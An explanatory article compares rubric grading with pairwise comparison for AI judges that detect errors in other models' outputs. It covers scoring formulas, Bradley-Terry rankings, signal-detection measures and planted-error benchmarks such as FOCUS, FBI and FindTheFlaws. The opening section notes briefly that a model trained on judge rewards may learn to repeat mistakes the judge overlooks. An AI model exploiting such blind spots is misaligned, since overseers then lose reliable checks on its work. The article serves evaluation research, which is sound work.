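# Rubric Grading and Pairwise Comparison: How Well AI Judges Detect Errors in Model Outputs

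## Two ways for an AI model to judge another model's output

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates another model's output. It receives a task, one or more responses to that task and an instruction, and it returns a verdict, usually with a short explanation. In rubric grading, the judge reads one response at a time and grades it against a rubric, which is a set of criteria or descriptions of score levels written in advance. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two responses to the same task and picks the better one. Developers use both methods to rank models, check new versions and provide rewards for training. A model trained on these rewards may learn to repeat mistakes that the judge overlooks, so it matters which method overlooks fewer.

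AI judges are used mainly because expert grading is slow and expensive. A simple program can mark a multiple-choice test but not a legal memo, because many different memos would be acceptable. Older automatic measures count how much wording a response shares with a reference answer, and Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, considered them ineffective for open-ended questions. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had practising lawyers evaluate AI-written legal work on 30 tasks. Their roughly 3,000 judgements took about 242 hours, valued at $48,500. Grading at that rate is impractical for the benchmarks now in use. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 chat models on 1,100 law and finance tasks with a total of 19,356 criteria. Grading every model once on all the criteria takes 387,120 verdicts, and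 the study repeated the grading three times in total.

### One mistake under a rubric

Take a small task: explain in a few sentences why ice floats on water. A model responds:

> Ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water. When water freezes, its molecules lock into an open lattice that takes up about 9% more room. Liquid water is densest at about 14 °C, so a cooling lake freezes from the top down.

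The temperature should be about 4 °C. The rest is right, and the mistake is easy to read past.

How rubric grading scores this answer depends on the kind of rubric. The simplest kind is a scale with a description for each level. Level 5 might mean "correct and complete", level 4 "correct but missing a step", level 3 "mostly correct, with a mistake in a detail", and so on. A judge would give the answer a 3 if it noticed the wrong temperature and a 5 if it didn't.

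A rubric can also ask for separate scores on dimensions such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. The ice response might get 3, 5 and 5. The average, 4.3, suggests a good response with a slight weakness, which partly hides the lower accuracy score. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026), which tests judges of images and of text about images, addresses this by using only the dimensions relevant to each error.

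Many recent benchmarks instead use yes/no criteria, each worth some number of points. In PRBench, professionals in law and finance wrote 10 to 30 criteria per task and gave each a nonzero weight from −10 to +10. Positive weights are for things a good response should contain, and negative weights are for faults, such as discussing a section of the US tax code irrelevant to the question. To keep the weights consistent, the professionals chose one of six severity levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", before choosing a number. A rubric of this type for the ice task could look like this.

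| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| States that ice is less dense than liquid water | +8 | Yes |
| Explains why water expands when it freezes | +6 | Yes |
| Mentions a consequence in nature | +2 | Yes |
| Gets a fact about water or ice wrong | −6 | Yes |

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, an open-source toolkit for rubric grading, turn such verdicts into a score by dividing the points earned by the most that a response could earn:

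$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_i v_i w_i}{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $v_i$ is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The ice response scores (8 + 6 + 2 − 6) / 16, or 0.625. If the judge misses the mistake, it answers "no" to the last criterion and the score is a perfect 1.

The sum is calculated in different ways, some of which affect how errors count. A response that earned none of the positive points and also got a fact wrong would score −6/16. Rao and Callison-Burch raise negative totals to zero, so that response would score the same as a blank one. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) keeps negative totals. Its judge also gives each criterion an integer score instead of a yes or no, and this score is multiplied by the criterion's weight. Scores of 4 and 2 on criteria weighted 10 and 5 add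 50 units, and a score of 3 on a fault weighted −10 subtracts 30. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, uses pass/fail verdicts and divides the weight of the criteria passed by the total weight. With only the three positive criteria above, the ice response would score 1 under that rule, whether or not the judge noticed the temperature error.

(A warning about vocabulary: many papers, LifeSearch among them, call each single criterion "a rubric". Here a rubric is always the whole set.)

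### The same mistake in a pair

In pairwise comparison, the judge compares the ice response with a second response. Suppose the second is identical except that it gives 4 °C. The judge has to find only that one difference, then know which temperature is right. In the prompt that Zheng and colleagues wrote, the judge explains its reasoning and then answers A, B or C, where C means a tie.

If ties are allowed, a judge that finds no difference between the two versions can return a tie. Otherwise, it must name a winner, and it will pick the correct version about half the time by luck.

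Suppose the other response is correct but only one sentence long. A judge could notice the wrong temperature and still prefer the faulty response because it explains more. It would then look as if the judge had missed the error. The opposite problem arises when both responses are wrong. Zheng and colleagues describe a case in which two chatbots totalled a bookshop bill at $115 and $295. GPT-4 called the second total correct, although it found the right answer, $280, when given the problem by itself. A pairwise verdict only ranks the two responses, so the preferred response may also be wrong.

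Judges also tend to favour a response because of its position (order bias). The usual remedy is to run the comparison twice, with the positions swapped, and combine the two verdicts. Zheng and colleagues (2023) declared a win only if the same response won both times, and otherwise a tie. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, counted a win and a tie as a win, and recorded a tie only when both runs tied or the two runs named different winners. If the correct ice response wins when it comes first and ties when it comes second, the first rule records a tie and the second records a win, so only the second credits the judge with telling the responses apart. With a large number of comparisons, it takes less compute to run each pair once in a random order and let the effect average out.

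### How many choices become a ranking

A single choice orders two responses. To rank several models, evaluators collect many choices and fit a statistical model to them, most often the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each competitor $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}$$

Suppose model A beats model B in 75 of 100 comparisons, B beats model C in 60 of 90, and nobody has compared A with C. A's odds against B are 3 to 1, so $\theta_A-\theta_B=\ln 3\approx 1.10$. B's odds against C are 2 to 1, so $\theta_B-\theta_C=\ln 2\approx 0.69$. The formula uses only differences in strength, so the overall level is arbitrary. Yang and colleagues set it by making the strengths sum to zero, which gives A about 0.96, B about −0.14 and C about −0.83. These strengths imply that A's odds against C should be 3 × 2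 = 6 to 1, a win rate of about 86%. Real results rarely fit together this neatly, so the fitting procedure picks the strengths that make the observed results most probable.

The basic formula has no term for a tie, so evaluators forbid ties, drop them, count each as half a win for both sides, or use an extended model. The strengths also have no natural zero. If A, B and C had all put the same false statement into every response, their strengths could have come out the same. This limits the method's usefulness for finding errors, however many comparisons are made.

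The other drawback of pairwise comparison is the number of judge calls it requires. With $n$ models there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 20 models make 190 pairs per task, or 380 calls if every pair runs in both orders. Grading the same 20 responses one at a time takes 20 calls (more if each criterion gets its own call, as in Autorubric). Evaluators can skip many of the pairs because the Bradley-Terry model can rank models that were never compared directly, but the results are somewhat less precise.

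### One response or two, with or without criteria

In rubric grading, the judge sees one response and a set of criteria, while in the usual form of pairwise comparison it sees two responses and no criteria. The number of responses and the use of criteria can be chosen independently, which gives four possible methods.

| | One response | Two responses |
|---|---|---|
| **No written criteria** | Unaided single scoring. "Rate this explanation from 1 to 10." The ice response gets, say, an 8. | Pairwise comparison. "Which explanation is better?" The judge picks the 4 °C version, the 14 °C version or a tie. |
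| **Written criteria** | Rubric grading. "Grade this explanation against the criteria below." The ice response gets 0.625. | Pairwise comparison with criteria. "Which explanation is better under the rules below?" The judge picks one or a tie, overall or on each named dimension. |

Papers often call the left column "absolute" or "pointwise" judging and the right column "relative" judging. Neither label indicates whether the judge had criteria, which causes much of the confusion. An experiment that compares single scoring with pairwise comparison, both without a rubric, stays in the top row, so its result provides little evidence about rubrics. JudgmentBench compares rubric grading (bottom left) with pairwise comparison without the rubric (top right). If one method does better, the cause could be the second response, the missing rubric or both. Khan and colleagues ran all four combinations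 on the same set of errors, along with versions that used named dimensions, and that design can separate the two causes.

The line between the rows is not always clear, so one has to read a study's prompt to know which cell it belongs in. The single-scoring prompt of Zheng and colleagues tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but it doesn't describe what would earn a 4 or a 9. That is much closer to having no rubric, so the study belongs in the top row. (When they write that GPT-4 has a "relatively stable internal rubric", they mean that its scores were consistent, not that it used a written rubric.) Pombal and colleagues treat "direct assessment", a single number for a single response, as a separate method from rubric grading, but the number they asked for in their experiments was the share of criteria that the response satisfied.

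A reference answer, a known good answer given to the judge as a standard, can be used with any of the four. For the ice task, it would contain the figure 4 °C, so the judge could compare figures instead of recalling the correct one. A judge with one response and a reference has two texts to compare, much as in pairwise comparison, but the prompt identifies which one is good. The reference needn't come from a person. For mathematics questions, Zheng and colleagues had the judge solve the problem without seeing the responses, then put its solution, which could be wrong, into the prompt as the reference.

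### Where the two methods come from

Both methods are much older than language models. Until 1792, examiners at Cambridge read the candidates' papers and published a rank order that same night. That year, as student numbers grew, William Farish, the new proctor of examinations, had each examiner give every answer a number and ranked the students by their totals. Rubrics later added written grounds for the score. According to Yang and colleagues, education researchers value rubrics because they are transparent and consistent and leave a record of why a piece of work got its score.

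The theory of pairwise comparison comes from psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone started from the fact that a person shown the same two handwriting samples on different days may not always prefer the same one. Thurstone supposed that each look at a sample produces an impression that varies around a typical value, and that the person prefers whichever sample makes the stronger impression at that moment. How often one sample wins then measures how far apart the two are. In his simplest case, a sample that wins 75% of the time lies about 0.95 units above its rival, where one unit is the standard deviation of the impressions. Thurstone allowed no "equal" verdicts, and he applied the law to the school scales of his day for handwriting and English composition. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's 1952 model works much like Thurstone's simplest case, but with a logistic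 curve in place of the normal one. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already used the same model in the 1920s to rate tournament players.

AI judges arrived in 2023, when several groups tried them within a few months. Zheng and colleagues made the first systematic study, which defined pairwise comparison, single grading and grading with a reference as methods for a language model. They had six chatbots answer 80 two-part questions and compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4's pairwise choices agreed with the human ones 85% of the time on the first part of the questions, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. That result did a lot to make AI judges respectable, but it measured shared preference, so two readers who both overlooked a wrong temperature would still count as agreeing. Large rubrics for AI judges followed,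 including HealthBench, a 2025 set of 5,000 medical cases with 48,562 distinct yes/no criteria. PRBench took its scoring method from HealthBench.

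## What it means for a judge to detect an error

Suppose a judge answers "yes" to the criterion "Gets a fact about water or ice wrong" and scores the ice response 0.625. The score would be the same whether the judge caught the real mistake, 14 °C instead of 4 °C, or wrongly decided that ice can't take up 9% more room than water.

"Detecting an error" can mean any of four achievements, and a judge can stumble into each of them.

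| Achievement | On the ice response, the judge... | How it can happen by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging | says that the response contains a mistake | It objects to the 9%, which is right |
| Ranking | prefers the version with 4 °C | It guesses, or favours the position of that version |
| Locating | points to the last sentence | It objects to the lake freezing from the top down, which is also right |
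| Naming | says that the figure should be about 4 °C | Unlikely here, but a judge with one stock objection will sometimes be right |

### Flagging without naming, and the reverse

In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) gave judges answers that cited internet standards, some of which newer standards had replaced. The judges read one answer at a time, without a rubric, and chose a reason for each objection from a fixed list. In a pilot, Gemini 3.1 Pro saw the citation but neither the cited standard nor its replacement. It objected to all 24 outdated citations but gave the real reason, that a newer standard had replaced the cited one, for only 11. Its hit rate is 100% if any objection counts as detecting the error and 46% if the reason has to be right.

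Even the right reason can be a reflex. Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model, saw both documents and gave the right reason for 42 of 48 outdated citations. Shah and colleagues also asked about dates before the replacement existed, which made the same citations correct. Qwen objected to 43 of those 48 as well. Apparently it objected to old documents whatever the date, and the hit rate alone would have hidden this. (Two worked examples in the prompt cut the 43 to 5.)

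A judge can also avoid an error without mentioning it. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), eight language models played a court judge and ruled on cases in which counsel's argument contained a planted error. They adopted the error in 2.9% of 3,832 rulings. But with an ordinary prompt, they named and corrected it at a rate of only 0.09, which rose to 0.25 when the prompt stated their obligation to do so. The models may have remembered the real cases, so the low adoption rate doesn't prove that they checked counsel's argument.

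In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges had to say which way a body of evidence pointed, and they could answer that it conflicted. In some cases a judge returned a one-sided verdict even though it could quote one passage in support and another in refutation. The paper established this for two of its four judges. The other two failed a validity check on the questions used to test what a judge had recognised.

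### What a preference leaves out

If both responses about ice give the same wrong temperature, 14 °C, even a correct preference between them doesn't show whether the judge noticed the error. The judge might mention the error in its explanation, but an evaluator who records only the winner loses that remark.

Allowing ties doesn't solve this problem. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) sensibly includes a "no preference" option because two candidates may be equally correct or equally incorrect, but that verdict doesn't show which is the case.

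Human experts' preferences have the same gap. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, had clinicians choose between two AI answers to a medical question and also rate each answer for accuracy. The chosen answer was less accurate than the rejected one in only 2.1% of about 5,200 comparisons. In 39%, however, it was no more accurate, so something else must have decided most of those votes. The model that ranked first by preference got a failing accuracy rating 18.4% of the time. No number of preference votes could have revealed that figure. (The models answered different mixes of questions, so their failure rates aren't a fair ranking either.)

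### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and precision

The hit rate $H$ is the share of flawed responses that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of sound responses that it flags. Calculating them requires knowing which responses are flawed, which is why tests such as FBI and FOCUS plant known errors. Neither rate means much alone: a judge that rejects everything has a hit rate of 100%. Balanced accuracy combines the two:

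$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{H+(1-F)}{2}$$

A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50%, no matter how many of the responses are flawed. Qwen scores 49% because it flagged 42 of the 48 flawed responses but also 43 of the 48 responses without flaws.

The false-alarm rate $F$ also depends on what counts as a flag. When shown both documents, Gemini raised some objection to 22 of 48 answers that cited the current standard, a rate of 46%. It never objected that the standard was out of date or not yet in force, so the rate was zero for the error Shah and colleagues were testing.

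Someone who has to act on the flags will care more about precision, the share of flagged responses that really are flawed. If $\pi$ is the share of all responses that are flawed, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi H}{\pi H+(1-\pi)F}$$

Take a judge with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and give it 1,000 responses.

| Flawed responses | Hits | False alarms | Precision | Balanced accuracy | Plain accuracy |
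|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% | 85% | 85% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% | 85% | 89% |
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% | 85% | 90% |

The judge is equally good in every row. When flaws are rare, though, six of its seven flags are wrong, simply because there are so many sound responses to be wrong about. Plain accuracy moves the other way, and in the last row a judge that approved everything would beat this one with 98%. Precision from a test set that is half flawed therefore says little about precision in use. (If both rates are known, one can also correct the overall share of flawed responses that a judge reports.)

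Pairwise comparison has no direct equivalent of the false-alarm rate, because without ties one response always loses. To measure such a rate, an evaluator has to allow ties and include pairs in which neither response is worse, such as a sound response and a harmless edit of it. A judge that names a loser in one of these pairs has raised a false alarm. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) suggests that such verdicts are common. When GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored responses individually on a 10-point scale, the two responses to a question differed by an average of 0.19 and 0.36 points, respectively. In pairwise comparison the same judges still named winners, and on questions with almost no gap the winner often changed when they repeated the comparison.

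### Separating ability from strictness

A stricter judge usually flags more flawed responses (hits) and more sound ones (false alarms). Signal detection theory, which comes from research on human perception, measures separately how well a judge tells flawed responses from sound ones (its sensitivity) and how readily it flags a response (its criterion). *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the theory to models that oversee other models' recommendations. It points out that a change in either sensitivity or criterion can change accuracy, and that the two call for different remedies. Similarly, if adding a rubric raises the hit rate, the judge may have become better at telling flawed responses from sound ones, or it may just be flagging more responses.

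The model assumes that each response gives the judge an amount of evidence $x$ that something is wrong. For sound responses, $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For flawed ones, the mean is $d'$ ("d-prime") and the standard deviation is still 1. The judge flags a response if $x$ exceeds some threshold $k$. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution,

$$H=\Phi(d'-k),\qquad F=\Phi(-k)$$

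Solving for the unknowns, with $z$ as the inverse of $\Phi$, gives the two estimators that *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses for language models:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

The criterion $c$ is the signed distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two means. A judge with a positive $c$ is lenient and one with a negative $c$ is strict.

Now take a judge with $d'=1$ and no bias. Its threshold lies halfway between the means, at $d'/2$, so it flags a share $\Phi(d'/2)$ of the flawed responses and passes the same share of the sound ones. Its accuracy on single responses is therefore

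$$\Phi(d'/2)=\Phi(0.5)\approx 69\%$$

In a pair of one sound and one flawed response, the judge doesn't need a threshold. It rejects whichever response gives more evidence of a flaw. The difference between the two amounts has mean $d'$ and variance 1 + 1 = 2, and the judge is right whenever the difference is above zero:

$$\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})=\Phi(0.71)\approx 76\%$$

When a judge grades a single response, the average flawed case lies only $d'/2$ beyond the threshold, whereas in a pair the flawed and sound responses differ by the full $d'$ on average. The second response also adds noise, but this increases the total noise only by a factor of √2.

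| $d'$ | Accuracy on single responses | Accuracy on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% |
| 1 | 69% | 76% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% |
| 3 | 93% | 98% |

Psychologists know this well. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* gives the same 76% for people choosing which of two intervals contained a signal. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes the usual correction, multiplying by 1/√2 when estimating $d'$ from a choice between two alternatives.

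So raw accuracies from the two formats aren't comparable. Suppose a study finds 75% accuracy on single responses and 80% on pairs. Without bias, the single-response figure implies $d'=2z(0.75)\approx 1.35$, and the pairwise figure implies $d'=\sqrt{2}\,z(0.80)\approx 1.19$. If the model holds, the judge was better at telling flawed responses from sound ones when it saw one at a time. Another way to compare the formats is to score the two responses in each pair separately and count how often the flawed one gets the lower score, with half credit for ties. Over all possible pairs of a flawed and a sound response, this share is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). It doesn't depend on a threshold, and for $d'=1$ the model again predicts 76%.

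Bias widens the gap. A lenient judge with $d'=1$ and $c=1$ flags 31% of flawed responses and 7% of sound ones, and its balanced accuracy falls to 62%. In a pairwise comparison, this leniency cancels out because it applies to both responses. But as *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* points out, forced choices have their own position bias. If a judge with $d'=1$ adds one unit to the first response's score, its accuracy averages 71% over the two orders.

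### Where language models may not fit

One doubtful assumption is that the evidence has the same spread for sound and flawed responses. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on factual questions, using the probability that a model assigned to its own answer as the evidence. The spread was unequal in all 42 conditions. The slope that measures this ran from roughly 0.5 to 0.85, where equal spreads would give 1. These models were answering questions and weren't judging anyone else's work, so the result is only a warning. If it carries over to judges, $d'$ will partly depend on where the threshold happens to lie. A measure called $d_a$ allows for unequal spreads:

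$$d_a=\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\;[s\,z(H)-z(F)]$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation for sound responses divided by the standard deviation for flawed ones. *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* argues for using $d_a$ throughout research on human recognition memory. But estimating $s$ requires hit and false-alarm rates at several thresholds, so a yes or no from the judge isn't enough.

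Cacioli also tried to move the criterion with prompts. Prompting for caution hardly moved it and lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25, so telling an AI judge to "be strict" may not adjust its criterion as intended. His comparison of single answers with forced choices is less informative. The two estimates of sensitivity differed by 1.9 units on average, but one model got 97.5% of the forced choices right, and when accuracy is near 100%, a tiny change in it makes a large change in $d'$.

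The formula for pairs also assumes that the judge's impressions of the two responses vary independently. When one response is a copy of the other with an error planted in it, this is probably false, because whatever the judge thinks of the shared text applies to both. With a correlation of $\rho$ between the impressions, accuracy becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right)$$

At $\rho=0.5$ and $d'=1$, this is 84%. Two responses by different models have less in common, and differences in length or style can add noise unrelated to the error. The second response can also help the judge notice an error. A judge that sees 4 °C in one response and 14 °C in the other has a reason to question the figures that it wouldn't have from seeing either alone. That would be a real gain in sensitivity, beyond the seven points that come with the format.

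Finally, evidence is continuous in the model, but scores are coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge's single scores had only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt tied. GPT-5 then compared 3,662 pairs that had tied on single scores even though one response was better. It named a winner in 97.9% of them, with an accuracy of 78.5%, so the single scores had left out some information about which response was better. Equal scores can hide a real difference, as they did here, or mean that there is none, as they may have in *The Coin Flip Judge?*. An evaluator needs known answers to tell these two cases apart.

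### Right verdicts that miss the real flaw

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) measured whether a judge could tell that a solution was flawed separately from whether it could identify the error. The datasets contain long solutions to hard questions in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban, with experts' notes on what was wrong. For most sets, the judge read one solution without a rubric or a second response. It then called the solution correct or flawed and described any errors, and a Claude model checked whether that description matched the expert's.

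The science set has 191 graduate-level questions, each with a sound solution and a deliberately deceptive one. Experts edited most of the deceptive solutions to make the errors harder to see. The judge had to identify the first error.

| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Identified the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 62% | 53% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 42% | 65% |
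| o3-mini | 96% | 45% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 34% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 46% | 31% |

(The published tables treat "correct" as the positive class, so what they call specificity is the hit rate here.)

GPT-4o rejected three quarters of the flawed solutions but identified the first error in only 41% of them. At least 45% of its correct rejections were therefore based on something other than the first error. Some may have been based on a later error in the same solution, which didn't count. Judges can also disagree with experts about where a chain of reasoning first goes wrong. Even when o3-mini had the sound solution beside the flawed one, with both labelled, it matched the experts on only 74% of the flawed solutions. Such disagreement explains part of GPT-4o's shortfall, but 41% is still far below 74%.

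Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 62% of the sound solutions, so it would have rejected many of the flawed ones whether or not it detected the flaw. Its balanced accuracy was 67%, lower than GPT-4o's 70%, but its rates imply a higher $d'$, about 1.4 against 1.1. The difference in $d'$ could be due to chance, since there were fewer than 200 solutions of each kind. Claude was clearly stricter, however, with a $c$ of about −1.0 against −0.1 for GPT-4o.

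Strictness does not seem to be a fixed trait of a judge either. On the medical set, made up of GPT-4's answers to questions it mostly got wrong, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 56% of flawed answers and 6% of sound ones. Its $d'$ there is about 1.7, close to the science figure, but its $c$ is +0.7, so it was lenient on medicine even though it was harsh on science. Small judges may be more generally lenient. In *SLMJury* (2026), the three best small judges made 60–65% of their mistakes by accepting a wrong answer, though that share also depends on how many wrong answers they saw.

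Some of the sets have a label for every sentence, so they directly test whether a judge can locate an error. In arguments about surgery, o3-mini flagged 85% of the flawed sentences and 6% of the sound ones. In legal arguments, it flagged about half of the flawed sentences and 8% of the sound ones. The figure for flawed legal sentences is very uncertain because there were only 40 legal arguments.

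These judges are now old. For the AAAI conference, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) added stronger ones, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. The best result for identifying the first error rose only slightly on the science set, to 69%. On the mathematics set it rose from 75% to 87%, close to the 91% that o3 reached when given both solutions.

Even the stronger judges struggled on the programming set, where they assessed arguments about whether a program worked. The best judge identified what was wrong with an argument 77% of the time when its conclusion was wrong, and 40% of the time when it reached the right conclusion for faulty reasons. Human programmers did so 60% and 26% of the time. The low human figures suggest that some of these faults are debatable. Still, both people and models did much worse when the conclusion was right, and a test that labels solutions only by their final answers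 would count those faulty arguments as sound.

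## Tests in which known errors are planted

A tester can know exactly which responses are flawed by planting the errors. The tester usually starts with a good response and changes one thing for the worse, such as 4 °C to 14 °C. If the judge's verdict stays the same, the judge has missed the error. The tester also makes harmless edits, such as paraphrases, which shouldn't change the verdict. In principle, the planted errors give the hit rate and the harmless edits give the false-alarm rate, though the false-alarm rate is much harder to get in practice.

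### FOCUS: planted errors in answers and images

Khan and colleagues applied this method on a large scale in FOCUS, their benchmark for judges of image tasks. It covers image-to-text tasks, where a model answers a question about a picture, and text-to-image tasks, where a model draws a picture from a written prompt.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote sound answers to 600 questions and then altered them. In one answer listing the fruit on a table, it changed strawberries to raspberries. A related Gemini model drew pictures for 750 prompts and then edited them. It added a second banana to a picture of one, and changed the word "Breathe" on a foggy window to "Braethe". Human annotators compared every altered version with its original. They threw out errors that were too obvious and classified changes that shouldn't lower the score as harmless edits. This left 1,253 flawed answers, 1,844 flawed images and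 992 harmless edits.

The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B, all at their highest reasoning setting. Khan and colleagues gave them nine methods, and a "miss" means something slightly different in each format:

- In single scoring, the judge misses an error if the flawed version gets the same score as the original. With named dimensions, all the relevant scores have to stay the same.
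- In pairwise comparison, the judge sees both versions and misses the error if it doesn't pick the original. It may also answer that the two are equally good or that both are unacceptable. Each pair ran in both orders.
- In single scoring with a reference answer, the original serves as the reference, and the judge misses the error if it gives the flawed version a perfect score.

The ranges below run from the best judge to the worst.

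| Method | Flawed answers missed | Flawed images missed |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided single scoring | 32–44% | 46–55% |
| Single scoring with a generic rubric | 37–48% | 46–56% |
| Single scoring on named dimensions | 25–33% | 33–47% |
| Single scoring with dimensions and a rubric for each | 25–38% | 32–48% |
| Pairwise comparison | 13–23% | 32–36% |
| Pairwise comparison with rules | 13–21% | 32–35% |
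| Pairwise comparison on named dimensions | 12–16% | 18–26% |
| Pairwise comparison with dimensions and rules | 12–17% | 18–25% |
| Single scoring with a reference answer | 15–22% | 22–30% |

Pairwise comparison did much better on these figures, although some of the gap comes from the format itself, as signal detection theory predicts. All four judges missed more flawed answers with the generic rubric than without it, by 0.2 to 6 points. The rubric describes five levels from "poor" to "excellent" in the same words for every question, so nothing in it would prompt a judge to check the fruit in the picture again. A rubric written for the task might do better, but FOCUS didn't test one.

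Named dimensions helped more. For answers, they included relevance, trustworthiness, visual grounding and completeness, and they cut misses in single scoring by 4.5 points (Gemini) to 17 points (Claude). In pairwise comparison, they helped most on images, where Gemini's misses fell from 32% to 18%.

Detection also depended on the kind of error. Single scoring did worst on answers with a wrong visible detail, such as an object or a colour, or a wrong reading of the context, such as a kimono changed to a sari. Pairwise comparison found far more of both. With images, both formats did worst on pictures that violated physics or common sense, such as one edited to show a trampoline that stays perfectly flat under a bowling ball.

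### What the judges did with harmless edits

The judges also reacted to harmless edits, so these hit rates alone don't settle the question. In unaided single scoring, Gemini gave 57% of the harmlessly edited answers a different score from the originals. In pairwise comparison, it did not rate the two versions as equal in 85% of cases.

Khan and colleagues report how often the verdict changed but not in which direction. A false alarm is a verdict against the edited version, so a change in which Gemini scored a paraphrase higher than the original would not be one.

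One can still work out what the figures would imply under different assumptions. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate gives 0 for a judge that flags flawed and sound responses equally often, and 100 for a perfect one. (Balanced accuracy is half this number plus 50.) Suppose first that every change on a harmless edit was a false alarm. For Gemini's unaided judgements of answers, this gives

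$$\text{single: } 67.7-56.6=11.1\qquad \text{pairwise: } 86.9-85.4=1.5$$

Single scoring now looks better, and pairwise comparison looks nearly worthless. But a judge with no real reason to prefer either version should favour the edit about as often as the original. If only half the changes were downgrades, the result is

$$\text{single: } 67.7-28.3=39.4\qquad \text{pairwise: } 86.9-42.7=44.2$$

and pairwise comparison is ahead again. The other judges show similar swings.

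| Judge | Single, all changes count | Pairwise, all changes count | Single, half count | Pairwise, half count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1 | 1.5 | 39.4 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 29.8 | 43.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5 | −10.0 | 30.0 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9.4 | −0.3 | 34.4 | 42.7 |

For Gemini the break-even point is two thirds. If fewer than two thirds of the changes were downgrades, pairwise comparison did better, and if more were, single scoring did. (This assumes the same share in both formats, which needn't be true.)

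There is reason to expect a share near one half, because every pair ran in both orders, and a judge that always picks the first version would pick the original once and the edit once. The single-scoring figures may also overstate how well judges detect errors, because a "miss" is a score that stays the same, so a flawed answer whose score went up would count as a hit. If many of the score changes on harmless edits were random, some of those on flawed answers probably were too.

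On the other hand, the harmless edits began as attempts to plant errors, and annotators then decided that they shouldn't lower the score. A judge might reasonably find some of them slightly worse than the original. That would push the share of downgrades above one half, but it would then be odd to call those downgrades false alarms. The published table is consistent with both readings. Separate counts of the scores that rose and fell would help a lot, as would scoring the unaltered originals a second time to see how often scores change by chance.

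The results with a reference answer don't have the same ambiguity, because any score below perfect counts against the response. They are not reassuring. Gemini gave less than a perfect score to 85% of the flawed answers and also to 83% of the harmless edits, a difference of 2 points. For all four judges the difference was between 2 and 5 points on answers and between 5 and 9 on images. Either these judges are extremely fussy when they have a reference, or a good many of the harmless edits weren't so harmless. (The flawed versions may still have received lower scores within the "less than perfect" group.)

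The gain from named dimensions also looks smaller when compared with the results on harmless edits. With named dimensions, GPT-5.4's hit rate on answers in single scoring rose from 56% to 72%, but the share of harmless edits on which its scores changed also rose, from 52% to 72%. Part of this may be because a judge that gives more scores has more chances for one of them to change. If each of three scores has a 30% chance of changing for no good reason, and they vary independently, at least one will change 66% of the time.

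For images, the advantage of pairwise comparison nearly disappears even if only half the changes count. The four judges then score 28 to 31 with unaided single scoring and 27 to 33 with pairwise comparison. So FOCUS gives decent evidence that pairwise comparison catches more planted errors, but much weaker evidence that it is better at telling flawed responses from sound ones. Khan and colleagues recommend pairwise comparison with named dimensions, which is sensible for someone who knows that one of two near-identical responses is worse, but less obviously right for someone who doesn't know whether either is.

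### FBI: the same test on text in 2024

FOCUS follows the design of FBI, an earlier test by some of the same researchers. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) planted 1,884 errors in GPT-4-Turbo's answers to text prompts. The errors cover long-form writing, facts, instruction following and reasoning, and range from misspellings to wrong formulas. FBI also has 516 harmless edits, many of them paraphrases by another model. The judges it tested are now very old, so their miss rates are weak evidence about current judges, but the pattern across methods is still interesting.

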